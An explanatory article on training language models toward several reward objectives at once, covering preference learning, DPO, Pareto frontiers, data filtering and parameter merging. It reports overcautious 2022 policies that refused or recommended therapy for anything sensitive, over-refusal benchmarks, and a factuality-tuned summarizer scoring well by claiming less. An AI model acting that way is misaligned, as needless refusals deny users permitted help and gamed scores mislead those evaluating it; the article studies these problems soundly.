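# Reconciling conflicting reward objectives in language-model training: data selection, parameter merging and algorithmic balancing

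## Several reward objectives for one model

Multi-objective alignment is the practice of fine-tuning one language model toward several qualities, or objectives, at once. A company that builds an assistant may want it to answer fully, refuse to help with crimes, and get its facts right. Training that improves the model on one objective can make it worse on another. The usual example is helpfulness and harmlessness, since a model that declines every delicate request is harmless but not very useful, and one that answers every request will also help people commit crimes.

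Training a model on one objective can make it much worse on another. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Meta's Llama-3 with a harmless rate of 46.73% and trained it further in two separate runs. Training on safety data alone raised the harmless rate to 90.38% but lowered the win rate on helpfulness from 50% to 35.90%. Training on helpfulness data alone raised the win rate to 68.32% but lowered the harmless rate to 30.00%.

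### Learning from preference pairs

A pretrained language model predicts text, and developers usually first teach it to behave like an assistant by having it imitate good answers. The next stage uses comparisons, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal one. The training data consists of preference pairs. In each pair, a judge (a person or, now often, another model) has marked one of two responses to a prompt x as better.

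To turn comparisons into scores, most methods borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to about 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of them, and the scores have no natural zero.

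A reward model is a network, often a language model with an extra output layer, that learns to produce such scores. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over pairs of responses, where y_w is the better response and y_l the worse. This raises the better response's score relative to the worse one's.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then stands in for the human judge. The language model, seen as a probability distribution π over responses and called the policy, writes answers, and an algorithm adjusts it to maximize

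E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the model before this stage, and is multiplied by a coefficient β. Without a penalty like this, the policy can start producing strange text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

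In theory, this objective has an exact solution, a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Training therefore reweights the responses the reference model would already give. A reward gap of 1 between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-reward one by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) exploits that solution to skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula round to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) equals β · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimize directly on preference pairs:

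L = −E log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Each step raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one. The step is large when the policy's implied scores rank the pair wrongly and small when they already rank it correctly. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a naive version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

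The paper that introduced DPO also compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that RLHF most often used at the time. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same movement away from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. DPO and PPO aim at the same objective, so a curve of experimental results depends on the algorithm as well as the problem.

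### Helpful and harmless, 2022

Both methods work from a single score or a single "better" label per pair. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, was an early attempt to see what happens when that label has to cover two qualities. It used two separate sets of preference pairs. For the first, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text task and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the second, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more *harmful* reply, so training counted the other reply as the better one.

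The team trained reward models on mixtures of the two sets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. A reward model trained on only one set scored far below chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant to the other set would score about 50%, so these models must have learned a rule that tends to pick the worse reply there. The rule is presumably something like "the reply that complies is better", which is right for a request to edit an essay and wrong for a request to plan a robbery.

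Reward models trained on a mixture, however, did well on both sets. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may first identify the kind of prompt and then score accordingly. If so, some of the apparent conflict comes from the difficulty of classifying prompts, which larger models should do better. The results fit this expectation. The team trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and gave the harmlessness loss a weight λ relative to the helpfulness loss. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and only 1.5% for the largest.

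Larger reward models were less sensitive to the balance, but this did not settle how a policy trained against them would behave. Earlier in the project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. The reward model scored these policies at the extreme top of the harmlessness range but only in the middle of the range for helpfulness.

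Bai and colleagues trace this to how they gathered the data. Replying "I can't answer that" earns a very good harmlessness score and takes little skill to learn, whereas being helpful takes a lot. Crowdworkers had also always chosen the more harmful reply, so the conversations became more harmful and never showed a very good answer to a harmful request. The team wanted a model that explains why the request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They partly restored the balance by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. In the crowdworkers' comparisons, the models trained on both objectives were very helpful and much less harmful than models trained on helpfulness alone.

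Not every pair of objectives conflicts. When the same team added comparisons of article summaries to its helpfulness and harmlessness data, large reward models did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone.

### Conflicts between criteria and conflicts between people

The term "conflicting preferences" covers two different things. One is a conflict between criteria, which a single judge can see in a single reply. A refusal, for example, is harmless but unhelpful. Sometimes a better reply resolves the conflict, as the hostage negotiator's would, but no such reply exists when the sentence that answers the question is itself dangerous.

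The other conflict is between people who apply the same criteria but weigh them differently. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is lethal. A hospital pharmacist and the parent of a troubled teenager may agree that giving the exact figure is more helpful and that leaving it out is safer, but the pharmacist wants it included and the parent doesn't. Rewording the reply won't satisfy both, though a model that could adjust to its user might.

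The standard method hides this second conflict. If 60 of 100 judges prefer one reply, Bradley-Terry records a score gap of about 0.4. It would record the same gap if every judge were unsure and chose that reply six times in ten. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) argue that training against one such reward produces uniform behaviour that fails to reflect the range of human values. It is hard to tell from the data how wide that range is. Bai and colleagues reported poor agreement, only about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, but that figure doesn't separate real differences in values from close calls and careless clicks.

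### Dominance, frontiers and hypervolume

Comparing models on two objectives at once needs some vocabulary from multi-objective optimization. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Take four invented models, scored from 0 to 10, where higher is better on both counts:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum with equal weights |
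|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Model B scores better than D in both columns, so it dominates D, and nobody who cares about these two scores has a reason to choose D. Model A does not dominate D, because D is slightly more harmless. Among A, B and C, any gain on one objective means a loss on the other, and these three make up the Pareto frontier. A frontier always depends on what is held fixed. In the table, that is the list of four models. In training, it includes the reference model, the KL penalty, the prompts and the reward models.

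Choosing among A, B and C requires judging how much each objective matters. The usual method is scalarization, which combines several scores into one number, most often by a weighted sum. The weights, listed in a vector w, are non-negative and add up to one. With equal weights, B comes first, as the last column shows. B stays first while the weight on helpfulness is between 0.4 and 0.6. A wins above that range, and C wins below it. The pharmacist, who might give helpfulness a weight of 0.8, would pick A, and the parent, who might give it 0.2, would pick C.

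A weighted sum can miss balanced models on the frontier. Had B scored 5 on both objectives, it would still lie on the frontier, since neither A nor C dominates it, but either A or C would have a higher sum whatever the weights. He and Maghsudi add that the outcome is sensitive to the weights, which people often choose subjectively. A weighted sum also tends to reward whatever is easiest to improve. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers construct preference data, describes this as one source of the "alignment tax", the loss on some qualities that comes with training for others. The therapy-recommending policies of 2022 fit that description well.

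A developer who pools helpfulness pairs and harmlessness pairs in one DPO run is weighting the two objectives, even without explicitly choosing weights. Huang and colleagues point out that the loss amounts to a weighted sum of the two separate losses, with each set's share of the pool as its weight.

Researchers who want to compare whole methods, each of which may yield a dozen models with different trade-offs, often use the hypervolume. The survey *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) defines it as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a chosen reference point. With two objectives the region is an area. For the table, take (0, 0) as the reference point and sweep along the helpfulness axis:

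- From 0 to 3, the best harmlessness on offer is 8 (model C), which gives 3 × 8 = 24.
- From 3 to 6 it is 6 (model B), which gives 3 × 6 = 18.
- From 6 to 8 it is 3 (model A), which gives 2 × 3 = 6.

The hypervolume is 48. Model D adds nothing, because its rectangle lies wholly inside B's.

If one set of models dominates another, its hypervolume is always higher, and *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) calls hypervolume the only common indicator that guarantees this. But a higher hypervolume does not prove dominance, and the ranking can depend on the reference point. Suppose one method produces only the two specialists, A and C, and another produces only B. Measured from (0, 0), the specialists have a hypervolume of 39 and B has 36. Measured from (2, 2), the same models score 11 and 16, so B ranks higher. Hypervolumes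 from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same scores, scales and reference point.

### Where the methods intervene

Methods for handling the conflict fall into three main families. Data selection decides before training which preference pairs the model learns from and in what proportions. Parameter merging takes several models, each already fine-tuned toward one objective or a skewed mix of objectives, and combines their parameters into a single model. Algorithmic balancing adjusts how the rewards, or the gradients (the directions in which each objective would move the parameters), are combined in each training update. Huang and colleagues, who divide earlier work this way, object that all three only force compromises along a fixed Pareto frontier.

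## Selecting and mixing the training data

The simplest way to train toward two objectives is to pool two sets of preference pairs and choose how much of each to include. The shares act as weights because DPO minimizes the average loss over the pool. If a share γ of the pairs comes from a helpfulness dataset and the remaining 1 − γ from a harmlessness dataset, that average is:

L_pool = γ · L_help + (1 − γ) · L_harm

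A single contested pair shows what the ratio controls. Suppose both datasets contain the same prompt with the same two responses: a, which answers, and b, which refuses. The helpfulness label favours a and the harmlessness label favours b. Write m for the policy's implied score of a minus its implied score of b. The pair then adds to the loss

−γ · log σ(m) − (1 − γ) · log σ(−m)

which is smallest when σ(m) = γ. With γ = 0.8, m comes to about 1.39, and if β is 0.1 the policy multiplies the reference model's odds of answering rather than refusing by about a million. With γ = 0.5, m is zero. The two labels cancel, and the odds stay where the reference model had them, as if nobody had labelled the pair at all.

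Adjusting γ cannot teach the model a response that is better than the winners in both datasets. The winner of a helpfulness pair is the more helpful reply, even if it is dangerous, and the winner of a harmlessness pair is often a refusal. A reply that declines the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest could lose to full compliance in one dataset and to a refusal in the other. Training on the pooled data would then lower that reply's probability through both comparisons.

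Developers often set the mixing ratio by rules of thumb, which Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) object takes a lot of expertise (*Mix Data or Merge Models?*). *Hummer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts the ratio while training a reward model with several objectives. Training starts with equal shares. Every 128 steps, each objective's share λ_i changes by η(ū − u_i), where u_i is the reward model's accuracy on that objective, ū is the average accuracy and η sets the size of the change. Objectives with below-average accuracy therefore get more data. The developer doesn't have to guess the ratio, but each batch still combines the objectives in a weighted sum.

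### Keeping the pairs on which the scores agree

A developer can choose individual pairs instead of changing the proportions, but this requires scores for each response. ArmoRM, a reward model that Haoxiang Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a response separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness and honesty. A developer can score an existing dataset with it once and then try any number of selection rules on those scores.

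In rejection sampling, the model in training writes several new replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer discards those that don't make a useful pair. Song lists RS-DPO, a 2024 method, among those that stabilize training with this kind of filter. The model's own replies have an advantage over those of a stronger model, which the model in training might never produce. But the model still learns little from a pair if one answer is perfect and the other is nonsense, or if the two are nearly equal in quality.

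This basic form of rejection sampling uses one score, while Reward Consistency, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses several. According to *STAGE* (2026), Reward Consistency keeps a pair in the training set only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every objective.

Take six invented pairs, with scores from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and then harmlessness:

| Pair | Request | Response A | Response B | Agreement filter |
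|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit an essay | Full edit (8, 9) | Spelling fixes only (5, 9) | Keeps, A better |
| 2 | Plan a robbery | A plan (7, 1) | Flat refusal (1, 9) | Discards |
| 3 | Explain a tax form | Step by step (7, 9) | Vague summary (4, 8) | Keeps, A better |
| 4 | Lethal dose of a painkiller | Exact figure (8, 3) | Helpline number (3, 9) | Discards |
| 5 | Store bleach safely | Partial advice (6, 7) | Full advice (8, 9) | Keeps, B better |
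| 6 | Lose ten kilos in two weeks | Crash diet (7, 3) | Flat refusal (3, 8) | Discards |

Pairs 1, 3 and 5 remain. Their labels no longer conflict, so a developer doesn't need to decide how much weight to give harmlessness. But helpfulness and harmlessness were never at odds on these prompts, and the model gets no training on questions about robberies, overdoses or crash diets.

A filter on a combined score can unintentionally have the same effect, because strong but opposite preferences on two objectives can cancel out in the weighted sum and look like indifference. With equal weights, the combined scores of the two responses differ by 1 point or less in pairs 2, 4 and 6, and by at least 1.5 in the other pairs. A developer who dropped pairs with a gap below 1.5 as close calls would therefore keep the same three pairs.

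Agreement also becomes rarer as the number of objectives grows. If 15 objectives each picked a winner by an independent coin toss, they would all agree on about one pair in 16,000. Real objectives overlap more than that, but agreement is still rare. *STAGE* applied the strict rule to 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each and 15 objectives. After the filter and some further sampling constraints, fewer than 2,000 training examples were left. To get back to 20,000, *STAGE* dropped strict filtering and paired responses from different models.

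Li and colleagues (2025) rewrite responses instead of discarding conflicting pairs. For pair 6, a third reply might explain why two weeks is too short and set out a three-month plan. If it scored 8 on helpfulness and 9 on harmlessness, it would beat both originals on both objectives. Pairing it with each original would then replace one conflicting pair with two on which the objectives agree, which is the kind of example the pooled datasets lack. Rewriting can't resolve the conflict in pair 2, though, because a more considerate refusal might score better than 1 on helpfulness but would never be as useful to a robber as the plan.

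### Keeping the top Pareto layers

The agreement filter compares two replies to one prompt. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, compared all the responses in a dataset with one another and trained on a few hundred of the best. Their method fine-tunes by imitation, so it needs good responses but no pairs. It runs as follows:

1. Reward models score every response on each objective, which makes each response a point in a space of rewards.
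2. The program collects the responses that no other response dominates. These make up the first Pareto layer. It sets them aside, finds the undominated responses among the rest, and repeats until it has enough data. With 11 weight vectors, the target was 550 responses.
3. For each weight vector, the program draws a line from the ideal point, where every reward is at its maximum, toward a compromise point that depends on the weights. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the line runs from (1, 1) through (0.8, 0.2). Along it, the shortfall on harmlessness is always four times the shortfall on helpfulness.
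4. The 100 collected responses nearest the line become the training set for that weight vector's model.
5. Because 100 examples are easy to memorize, there is a second round. Three of the new models (the two specialists and the balanced one) write replies to 10,000 prompts, the program filters these in the same way, and each model trains on 50 more.

Using a line to select responses can find balanced ones that a weighted sum would never rank first, such as those in a dent in the frontier. When Gu and colleagues built a dataset with such a dent, selection by weighted sum chose no responses from it.

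Training 11 versions of Llama-2 7B for helpfulness and harmlessness with this method took 55.87 GPU hours, about 42% of the 132.47 hours that Rewards-in-Context, a method that writes target scores into the prompt, needed on the same task. The method also had a higher hypervolume than Rewards-in-Context, 0.7526 against 0.6325. The paper counts a response as collapsed if it repeats a short phrase more than three times or contains fewer than five words. By this definition, 7.03% of the method's responses collapsed, compared with 41.88% for Rewards-in-Context.

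Training on a small amount of good data seems to provide most of the protection against collapse. When Gu and colleagues ran only the first round and picked the top 100 responses by weighted sum, 6.74% of outputs collapsed, compared with 6.11% with Pareto layers and lines and 35.74% with fine-tuning on the full dataset. The layers and lines mattered more for the spread of trade-offs, but they leave the developer with a separate model for every weight vector.

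Scores are hard to compare across prompts because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the gaps between replies to the same prompt, so an 8 on one prompt may not mean the same as an 8 on another. Even if scores were perfectly comparable, a good reply about storing bleach would dominate the best possible reply about a lethal dose. The top layers may therefore fill with easy prompts, much as the agreement filter's selection does.

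### Measuring the conflict in a dataset

How much filtering a dataset needs depends on how much conflict it contains. The metric that Wu and colleagues proposed, Alignment Dimension Conflict, starts from a reward model trained on the whole dataset and records its accuracy u_s on each objective s. For each of the n objectives i, a copy of the model then trains further on that objective's data alone, after which its accuracy on s is ū_{i,s}. The metric ignores improvements and averages the squares of the drops:

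ADC = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_{s≠i} min(ū_{i,s} − u_s, 0)² / (n − 1) ]

Suppose extra training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 10 percentage points, and extra training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 2. The ADC is (10² + 2²)/2 = 52. Because the drops are squared, one large drop raises the ADC more than several small ones with the same total.

Wu and colleagues also built a dataset meant to have little conflict. They took 400 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large collection scored by GPT-4, and had GPT-4 name the quality on which each pair differed. GPT-4 then reduced the resulting 37 qualities to six: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. They assigned every pair in UltraFeedback to the quality on which the two responses' scores differed most. A stricter version, Hummer-F, drops pairs with a gap below 0.5 and keeps about 80% of the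 data.

Harmlessness isn't on the list, so the choice of qualities excludes much of the hardest conflict. Assigning each pair to one quality can also hide a conflict. If the longer reply in a pair scores 4 points higher on depth but 3 points lower on conciseness, the pair goes into the depth set without its conciseness label.

Yang and colleagues found that selecting data worked better than mixing it in a heuristic ratio on both models they tested, though only slightly better on one. They trained on ten preference datasets, using a heuristic mixture, ArmoRM's scores or Hummer's metric to choose the data. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all three runs scored about 92 on SaladBench, a safety test. They differed on OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal, meaning refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original model scored 26.97 (higher is better), the heuristic mixture 35.36, ArmoRM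 42.12 and Hummer 50.11. On the paper's overall measure, which averages the relative gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the heuristic mixture gained 3.85%, ArmoRM 7.68% and Hummer 10.16%, though the best merging methods gained more. For Mistral-7B, the same three gains were only 0.18%, 1.21% and 1.53%.

Another measure, the conflict rate, requires no training. It is the share of response pairs that two objectives rank in opposite order, excluding ties. In the table of six pairs, the rate is 3 in 5, because pair 1 is tied on harmlessness. A rate near zero means that the objectives nearly always agree, a rate near one means that they are opposed, and a rate of one half means that they are unrelated. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), two reward models for summaries, one for general quality and one for faithfulness, ranked responses almost independently. Even training a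 separate policy for each weight vector produced only a slight spread of outcomes. On dialogue, by contrast, the reward models disagreed systematically.

### Predicting which objectives will improve together

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether the conflict rate predicts the result of training. If it did, a developer would know in advance whether one model could serve both objectives. They paired helpfulness with each of seven other objectives. They trained with MODPO, a version of DPO that uses preference pairs for helpfulness and brings in the second objective through a reward model, and varied the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.8 or 0.9.

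Besides the conflict rate, they computed the correlation between scores on the two objectives. The reference model answered 400 prompts, and ArmoRM scored each answer on both objectives. The last column below gives the weights at which both scores rose above the reference model's.

| Second objective | Labels | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Human | 0.027 | 0.981 | All weights |
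| Coherence | Human | 0.067 | 0.911 | All weights |
| Complexity | Human | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity | Human | 0.226 | −0.162 | Only 0.9 |
| Concision | Human | 0.774 | 0.162 | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.164 | 0.879 | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.181 | 0.854 | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.192 | 0.810 | None |

The first five rows come from HelpSteer, a dataset with human scores, where the predictions matched the results well. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the model trained for correctness rose from 0.636 to 0.706 on correctness and from 0.621 to 0.702 on helpfulness.

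Verbosity and concision are the same human scores with the sign reversed, so their conflict rates add up to one. In about 77% of the pairs, people rated the more helpful reply as more verbose too. Training toward concision gave a clean trade-off with helpfulness. At a weight of 0.1, the average answer shrank from 202 words to 41, and helpfulness fell to 0.573. At 0.8, helpfulness reached 0.696, but the answers were rated more verbose than the reference model's. The averages do show a small joint gain at 0.4, where helpfulness was 0.628, compared with 0.621 for the reference model. The paper's table doesn't count this as a joint gain, presumably because the difference is small enough to be noise.

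The predictions failed on UltraFeedback, which uses GPT-4 scores. The second objective got worse at every weight, even though conflict was moderate and the correlations were high. Truthfulness, for example, fell from 0.602 to between 0.419 and 0.507. The reason may be that the trained models' outputs became long and repetitive. The reference model averaged 234 words per response, while some trained models averaged over 900, and more than 95% of their responses repeated some four-word sequence.

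Tsoi and Dönmez then generated new responses from the same models with a penalty on repetition. Average length fell by more than half on UltraFeedback and by nearly half on HelpSteer. The HelpSteer scores barely changed, but each UltraFeedback pair gained at least 0.10 on both objectives. Compared with a reference model under the same penalty, honesty and instruction-following now rose together with helpfulness at every weight, but truthfulness still fell.

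So the measurements may have been roughly right about two of the three UltraFeedback pairs, and rambling text may have hidden the improvement. Alternatively, ArmoRM may just score repetitive text lower, and the answers may have been no better in substance. The same reward model scored both rounds, and the penalty changed wording and content as well as length.

The study also does not isolate the effect of human labels. Tsoi and Dönmez used Llama-2-7B for HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B for UltraFeedback, trained the HelpSteer model for longer, and ran each configuration once. The maximum length of a training example also affected the results. A limit of 512 tokens instead of 2,048 kept only about a third of the HelpSteer pairs and hardly changed the conflict rate, but correctness and helpfulness then improved together only at weights up to 0.4.

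Conflict between rewards can also change during training, which a rate computed once beforehand can't capture. *GD²PO* (2026) found that for some models, disagreements between rewards occurred mostly early in training and soon faded, while for others they lasted longer or peaked later. Disagreements between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout training.

### What filters discard and what they let through

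The six-pair example suggests that an agreement filter discards the hard cases. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether excluding conflicting pairs lowers reward. Its method has a budget of 300 labels per round and chooses which response pair to label on which objective. The paper compared this method with a version that had the same budget but could not select conflicting pairs. Excluding conflicts lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The losses were largest for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, where conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the unrestricted method's choices.

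Vu and colleagues' explanation is that a conflicting pair keeps producing updates throughout training. Suppose one objective favours response A with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The policy can't match both, and even at 0.5 it is off by 0.4 from each, so at least one label should produce a sizeable update. On a pair without conflict, the updates shrink to nothing once the policy has learned the shared answer.

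A large update may not be useful. At 0.5, with equal weights, the two labels push equally hard in opposite directions and cancel, as they do in pooled DPO at γ = 0.5. Vu and colleagues used a training procedure designed to handle conflicting gradients, and their selection rule favours conflicting pairs, so excluding those pairs was bound to hamper it. Reward models also supplied both the labels and the final scores. The result is good evidence against treating every conflict as noise, but it doesn't show that a developer running ordinary DPO should keep every conflicting pair.

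Filters also inherit the errors of the models that score the data. Song argues that the reliability of the judge sets an upper bound on the quality of alignment, and lists known biases of language-model judges, which tend to favour longer responses, responses from their own model family, and whichever response comes first. Requiring several scores to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share. If two reward models both overrate length, they will agree most often on pairs in which one reply is much longer, so the filter will keep those pairs.

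One of Tsoi and Dönmez's smaller experiments seems to be an example of this. They split the UltraFeedback pairs for helpfulness and instruction-following by whether the two objectives agreed, and trained a separate instruction-following reward model on each part. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the policy that used the agreeing pairs wrote 676 words on average and scored 0.475 on instruction-following, below the reference model's 0.509. The policy that used the conflicting pairs wrote 212 words and scored 0.511, but its helpfulness was lower, at 0.412 against 0.451. The two parts also differed in size, so length bias may not fully explain the results.

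## Merging the parameters of separately trained models

Data selection fixes the balance between objectives before training starts, so a developer who later wants a more cautious model has to train again. Parameter merging lets the developer choose the balance after training a separate model, or expert, for each objective. Changing the balance then takes only arithmetic on the experts' parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what a network computes.

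Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) found in *Rewarded soups* that averaging the parameters of models trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards often works, as long as the models all start from the same pretrained model. This isn't obvious, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and the average of two good networks can be useless.

### Rewarded soups

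The method has three phases:

1. *Training.* The developer trains N experts from one shared starting model, each on a different reward. Expert i ends up with parameters θ_i. The runs don't depend on one another, so they can take place at the same time or on different computers.
2. *Selection.* The developer picks non-negative coefficients λ₁, …, λ_N that sum to one and computes the merged parameters Σ λ_i θ_i. Many sets of coefficients are cheap to try, because each needs only a test on some validation prompts. The developer keeps the set that scores best on whatever the user cares about.
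3. *Inference.* The merged model answers prompts like any other model. It is the same size as one expert and costs no more to run.

The usual alternative is to train a new model on the weighted sum Σ w_i R_i for every weight vector w. With two rewards and 11 weight vectors, that takes 11 training runs, while a soup takes two. The weights w combine rewards before training, whereas the coefficients λ combine parameters after it, so merging with λ = (0.8, 0.2) may not produce the same model as training with w = (0.8, 0.2).

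Rame and colleagues rest the method on two working hypotheses. They call the first *linear mode connectivity*. For every reward R_k and every choice of coefficients,

R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i)

A merged model scores at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of the experts' scores. If the helpfulness expert scores 8 on helpfulness and the harmlessness expert scores 3 on it, an even merge has to score at least 5.5 on helpfulness.

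This is plausible because the experts share a starting point. Two networks trained from different random starts may store the same feature in different neurons, so averaging them mixes unrelated numbers. Fine-tuning moves a pretrained model's parameters only a little. Rame and colleagues show that when experts stay close together, the merged network's output is approximately the average of their outputs, with an error that shrinks with the square of the distance between them. The hypothesis still held when the team doubled the number of training steps, which might be expected to drive the experts apart.

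The second hypothesis, *Pareto optimality*, is much stronger. It holds that the merged models cover the whole frontier, meaning that merging with the right λ can reach any undominated trade-off that the training procedure could reach. If so, any user whose preferences amount to a weighted sum of the rewards can get an optimal model by merging. Because the true frontier is unknown, the team could only compare merged models with models trained on weighted sums.

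The main language experiments used LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in early 2023, so they are now dated. The team trained one expert to write complete summaries and another to write factual ones, then merged them in varying proportions. On both datasets, the merged models scored above the straight line between the two experts, as the first hypothesis predicts. To compare whole frontiers, the team measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, so lower is better, unlike with the hypervolumes in earlier sections.

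| Dataset | Merged experts | Weighted-sum training |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Weighted-sum training was about 7% better on the news stories, and merging was about 1% better on the Reddit posts. This is a good result for merging, which needs two training runs instead of one per weight vector. However, the test was narrow because the outputs were one-sentence summaries of at most 32 tokens.

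Merging changed how much detail the models included when summarizing a story about vigilante mobs in Malawi who attacked suspected vampires. The completeness expert's summary included the killings, the United Nations, the US embassy and the no-go zones. These details gradually disappeared as the factuality expert's share increased, and the factuality expert's own summary read only: "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The merged models' sentences all stayed grammatical. The example suggests that a model can score well on factuality by claiming less.

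The same team tested merging on an assistant that answered Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The experiment did not test the conflict between those objectives, because all its reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training.

### When a merged model falls short of the frontier

The first hypothesis can be true while the second is false. Take a toy model with only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

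R₁ = −(x² + 4y²)

R₂ = −(4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²)

The highest possible score on each is zero. The expert for R₁ reaches it at (0, 0) and the expert for R₂ at (1, 1).

| Model | Parameters (x, y) | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert for R₁ | (0, 0) | 0 | −5 |
| Expert for R₂ | (1, 1) | −5 | 0 |
| Even merge of the experts | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Trained on the equal-weight sum | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.8 | −0.8 |

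The experts average −2.5 on each reward and the merged model scores −1.25, so the first hypothesis holds. It also holds for uneven merges, since a merge at (t, t) scores −5t² on R₁, while the weighted average of the experts' scores is −5t, which is lower whenever t is between 0 and 1. The second hypothesis fails because the model in the last row scores higher than the merged model on both rewards. It fails for uneven merges too, because for any mixture of these two experts, direct training can produce a model that scores higher on both rewards.

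This happens because the two rewards differ in how sensitive they are to each parameter. An error in y lowers R₁ four times as much as the same error in x, and the reverse is true for R₂. Direct training can therefore put x close to the second expert's value and y close to the first expert's, but merging can't because it applies one coefficient to both parameters. If both rewards were equally sensitive to x and y, the best compromise for equal weights would be (0.5, 0.5), and merging would find it exactly.

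Rame and colleagues derived a limit on the loss for rewards of this quadratic form. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures on any parameter, and suppose each expert falls short of the other by Δ on the other's reward. For a user who weighs the rewards equally, their formula simplifies to

loss ≤ (Δ/4) · [(M − 1)/(M + 1)]²

In the example, M is 4 and Δ is 5, so the loss can be at most 0.45. The difference between −0.8 and −1.25 is also 0.45, so the example is the worst possible case for its curvatures. With M = 10 and the same Δ, the loss could reach 0.84.

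A language model's rewards are not quadratic, and its billions of parameters interact, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate how much a particular merge will lose. The formula does suggest that merging should do worse when the rewards are very different, which matches the results of Rame and colleagues' experiments with images. In captioning, merging did best relative to weighted-sum training when two quality measures were similar, and worse with METEOR, an outlier among the five measures. It also did worse in image generation when they added a reward that was inversely correlated with image quality. In a third task, finding objects in pictures, an even merge of experts for small, medium and large objects only matched the starting model's performance. This weakness matters for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a developer has most reason to want an adjustable balance when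 the objectives conflict.

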